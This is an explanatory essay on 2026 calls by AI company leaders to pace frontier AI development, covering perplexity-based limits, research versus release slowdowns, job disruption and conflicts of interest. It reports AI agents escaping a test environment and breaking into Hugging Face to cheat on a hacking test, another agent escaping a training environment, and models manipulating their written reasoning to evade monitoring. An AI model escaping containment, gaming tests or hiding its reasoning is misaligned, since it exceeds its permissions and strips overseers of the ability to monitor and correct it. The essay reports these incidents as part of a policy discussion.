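In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), one reason was that "societal structures" might not keep up. The next month Anthropic's rival OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

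A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, until people can no longer understand or control the process. They did not say what should trigger a slowdown or who should order it.

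The companies were asking for the option to slow AI development later. Inspections and reliable ways to track chips take time to set up, so a government that waits for an emergency may be unable to slow development. Preparing these tools requires giving up much less than a pause would, so someone who doubts that a pause will ever be necessary could still support the preparation.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke more directly about society. He said on a podcast that developers may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This was OpenAI's old argument about adaptation, now applied to development as well as release. The Hugging Face break-in had just shaken him, so he was probably thinking more of insecure software than of unemployed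 workers.

### Two essays in September

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company understood its systems well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer. One of OpenAI's main safety methods is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

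Pachocki wanted both research and training to depend on how confident developers are in their safeguards. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily at first and that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would later enforce common safety standards. Above all, he wanted to prevent people from losing control of AI that improves itself.

He also gave two reasons to keep going. The first, which he thought was the strongest argument for speed, is that defenders need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other people's AI. The second is that safety methods have often come out of general progress. For example, researchers could not read a model's written reasoning until someone built models that reasoned in writing. If that pattern continues, a complete halt would also hold back safety research, though a slower pace would leave more time to study each new system.

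Amodei published his own plan six days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
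- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wanted companies to spend enough time on each system to make it safe, without stopping training, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because AI was too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later systems. By 2026 he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

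Amodei knows the harm that delay can do, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A rough calculation shows how much added safety would justify a delay. Suppose that AI would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so about 1.5% would die during a two-year delay before they could benefit. For people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 1.5 percentage points. If AI's medical benefits arrive more slowly, a smaller reduction is enough.

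Other companies responded quickly. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei and that Altman told staff OpenAI was considering slowing down. OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In November, Amodei (2026) turned his plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles include mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

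On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, in which AI companies would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the systems do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

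Altman and Brockman tie the limits to human ability because even a perfectly aligned AI, one that fully shares human aims, might be "beyond our control" if it were far beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Plan A's pause ends when researchers learn to make powerful systems trustworthy, but Altman and Brockman's reasoning could justify keeping some limits after that.

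But the companies left out most of what a working rule would need. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They also remained firmly in favour of progress. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### How to measure the pace

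A shared limit requires a shared measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. If p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight possibilities. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, who thought this was better than limiting computing power. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and a limit on computing power would not account for those gains.

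Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on common measures, with the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought perplexity alone would make a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems by being rewarded for success. A company could also game the measure, and a cap would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

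*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, gives some evidence of how large that gap might be. Among models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a strict cap would stretch two years of progress to a little under four. The true slowdown could be smaller, because companies would move staff and chips to whatever the cap did not cover. But even one extra year is within the range Amodei hoped for, so a limit that companies can partly get around may be worth having while researchers look for a better one.

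### Slowing research or slowing release

A company can slow the research and training that produce new systems, or finish the systems and delay their release. Employers can also be slow to use systems already on sale. These delays protect people from different harms.

| What slows down | Accidents inside AI companies | Criminals using new AI | Job losses from AI already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
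| Research and training | Fewer | Fewer | Little change |
| Release of new systems | Little change | Fewer | Little change |
| Use by employers | Little change | Little change | Fewer |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and one of the models involved was an unreleased research system, so delaying its release would not have helped. Delaying a release is more useful against misuse. Axios reports that Claude Mythos found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Holding back such a model gives people time to repair their software before criminals have the same tool.

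But holding back finished systems for long would undermine OpenAI's original plan. If research continues at full speed while releases wait, the public eventually faces one large jump instead of several small ones, and until then a few companies have the most powerful AI to themselves. Slowing research while releasing safe systems fairly promptly would fit the plan better.

Neither proposal would do much in the near term to help people whose jobs current AI can already do. OpenAI described the gap between what AI could do in 2025 and how most people were using it as "immense". Even if every company had stopped training new models then, employers could have kept automating work with existing ones for years.

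### Proposals aimed at disruption itself

Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but neither of the developments that changed his mind was economic. He does say that more time for public debate would be good. Pachocki mentions the danger that a few people could gain extreme power, but treats keeping control of self-improving AI as by far the most urgent problem. The triggers that he, Altman and Brockman propose concern monitoring and safeguards, whereas Buterin's suggestion about Plan A used a level of unemployment.

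The companies mostly address job losses in documents separate from their proposals to pace development. In June, Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing advanced models and a separate policy framework for people who lose their jobs. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes an April OpenAI paper that proposed rethinking taxes and the length of the working day, and reports that many readers doubted the company's motives. OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *OpenAI industrial policy for the intelligence age*.

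In effect, the companies would slow AI down to avoid losing control of it, and would have governments compensate people for the disruption. There is a good argument for this division, since a government can support someone who has lost a job, but nobody can compensate humanity for a permanent loss of control. But the compensation may never come. Britain could have afforded to compensate its hand-loom weavers, and Parliament refused. A promise to help displaced workers would be more convincing if AI could spread through an occupation only after the money was available.

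Others have started with AI's effects on workers. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI called in July for action on social and economic disruption. Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, told him that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) classifies policies for workers as "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". The Luddites had asked for a kind of brake, the gradual introduction of machines, and a kind of buffer, a tax on machine-finished cloth to support displaced men. Only brakes change the speed of a transition, so a government could adopt the other three kinds of policy without delaying AI's benefits.

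Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, suggested in January 2026 that businesses might have to roll AI out more slowly to avoid civil unrest. His example was America's lorry drivers all losing their jobs at once. Slowing the use of AI has some practical advantages over slowing research. A government could limit AI in one occupation, such as lorry driving, and lift the limit as drivers retired or retrained. It could also act alone, since foreign companies cannot easily take over deliveries within the United States. Programmers would be harder to protect this way, because their employers compete with firms abroad.

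A rule that slows dismissals could also fail to help the people who need it. Early evidence on AI and jobs shows losses mostly among young people whom firms never hired, and protecting existing drivers does not help someone who would have become one. The rule would also delay cheaper goods for everyone else and, if driverless lorries turn out to be safer, a fall in road deaths.

### What one company can do alone

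Suppose the leading AI company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for a year. The rival catches up after three months and carries on, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by only about three months. It does little for workers, because employers who want to automate jobs can buy from the rival.

A pause by one company can still make accidents less likely. If each of four companies independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 18.5%. If one company paused, it would fall to 14.3%. The reduction would be smaller if the most careful company was the one that paused, as seems likely.

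Pausing also makes it harder for a company to compete. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki says OpenAI is working towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that speeding up research is the right collective choice.

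Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are an invented illustration of how much one company likes each outcome.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

The company prefers to race whatever the rival does. If the rival thinks the same way, both race and get 1, although both would prefer to slow down and get 3. A promise to slow down is not enough, because each would gain by breaking it, so they need someone who can punish cheating.

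The companies' leaders, however, describe different preferences. If Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, racing ahead of a cautious rival should be worth less to them than slowing down together. Changing the 4 in the table to a 2 is enough to make slowing down the best reply to a rival that also slows. In that case, the companies mainly need reliable evidence that the others are keeping their word, which outside evaluators could provide. Governments should probably still plan for the first set of preferences, since one company that holds them is enough to restart the race.

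American companies may also need government help to make any agreement, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce. Their agreement could not bind Chinese developers, and if China did not slow down, American companies could safely delay only while their lead lasted. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a government that enforced a long slowdown would have to accept large losses for investors.

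### Whose interests the rules would serve

The companies would also benefit from some of the rules they propose. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Testing and audits are a smaller burden for a rich company than for a new one. A common limit on the pace of development could also preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

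Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's fears are genuine but come second to his business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also objects that Amodei wants governments to require the kinds of testing Anthropic already does.

These are good reasons to have someone else write the rules, but they don't show that the danger is exaggerated. The conflict of interest may have more influence on what the companies leave out of their proposals. If they slowed research together, each would save money on training and keep its present customers, whereas slowing the use of AI in workplaces would cut their sales. So it is unsurprising that their plans concentrate on research and leave the disruption of work largely to governments.

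Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have the government's backing, but evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may hesitate to criticise it. If they earn far less than the company's engineers, they may also hope to be hired. Karpf thinks the closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

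Amodei's November plan partly answers this, because it would write the evaluators into law. They would still need a public body to appoint and pay them, and the power to stop a training run without the company's permission.
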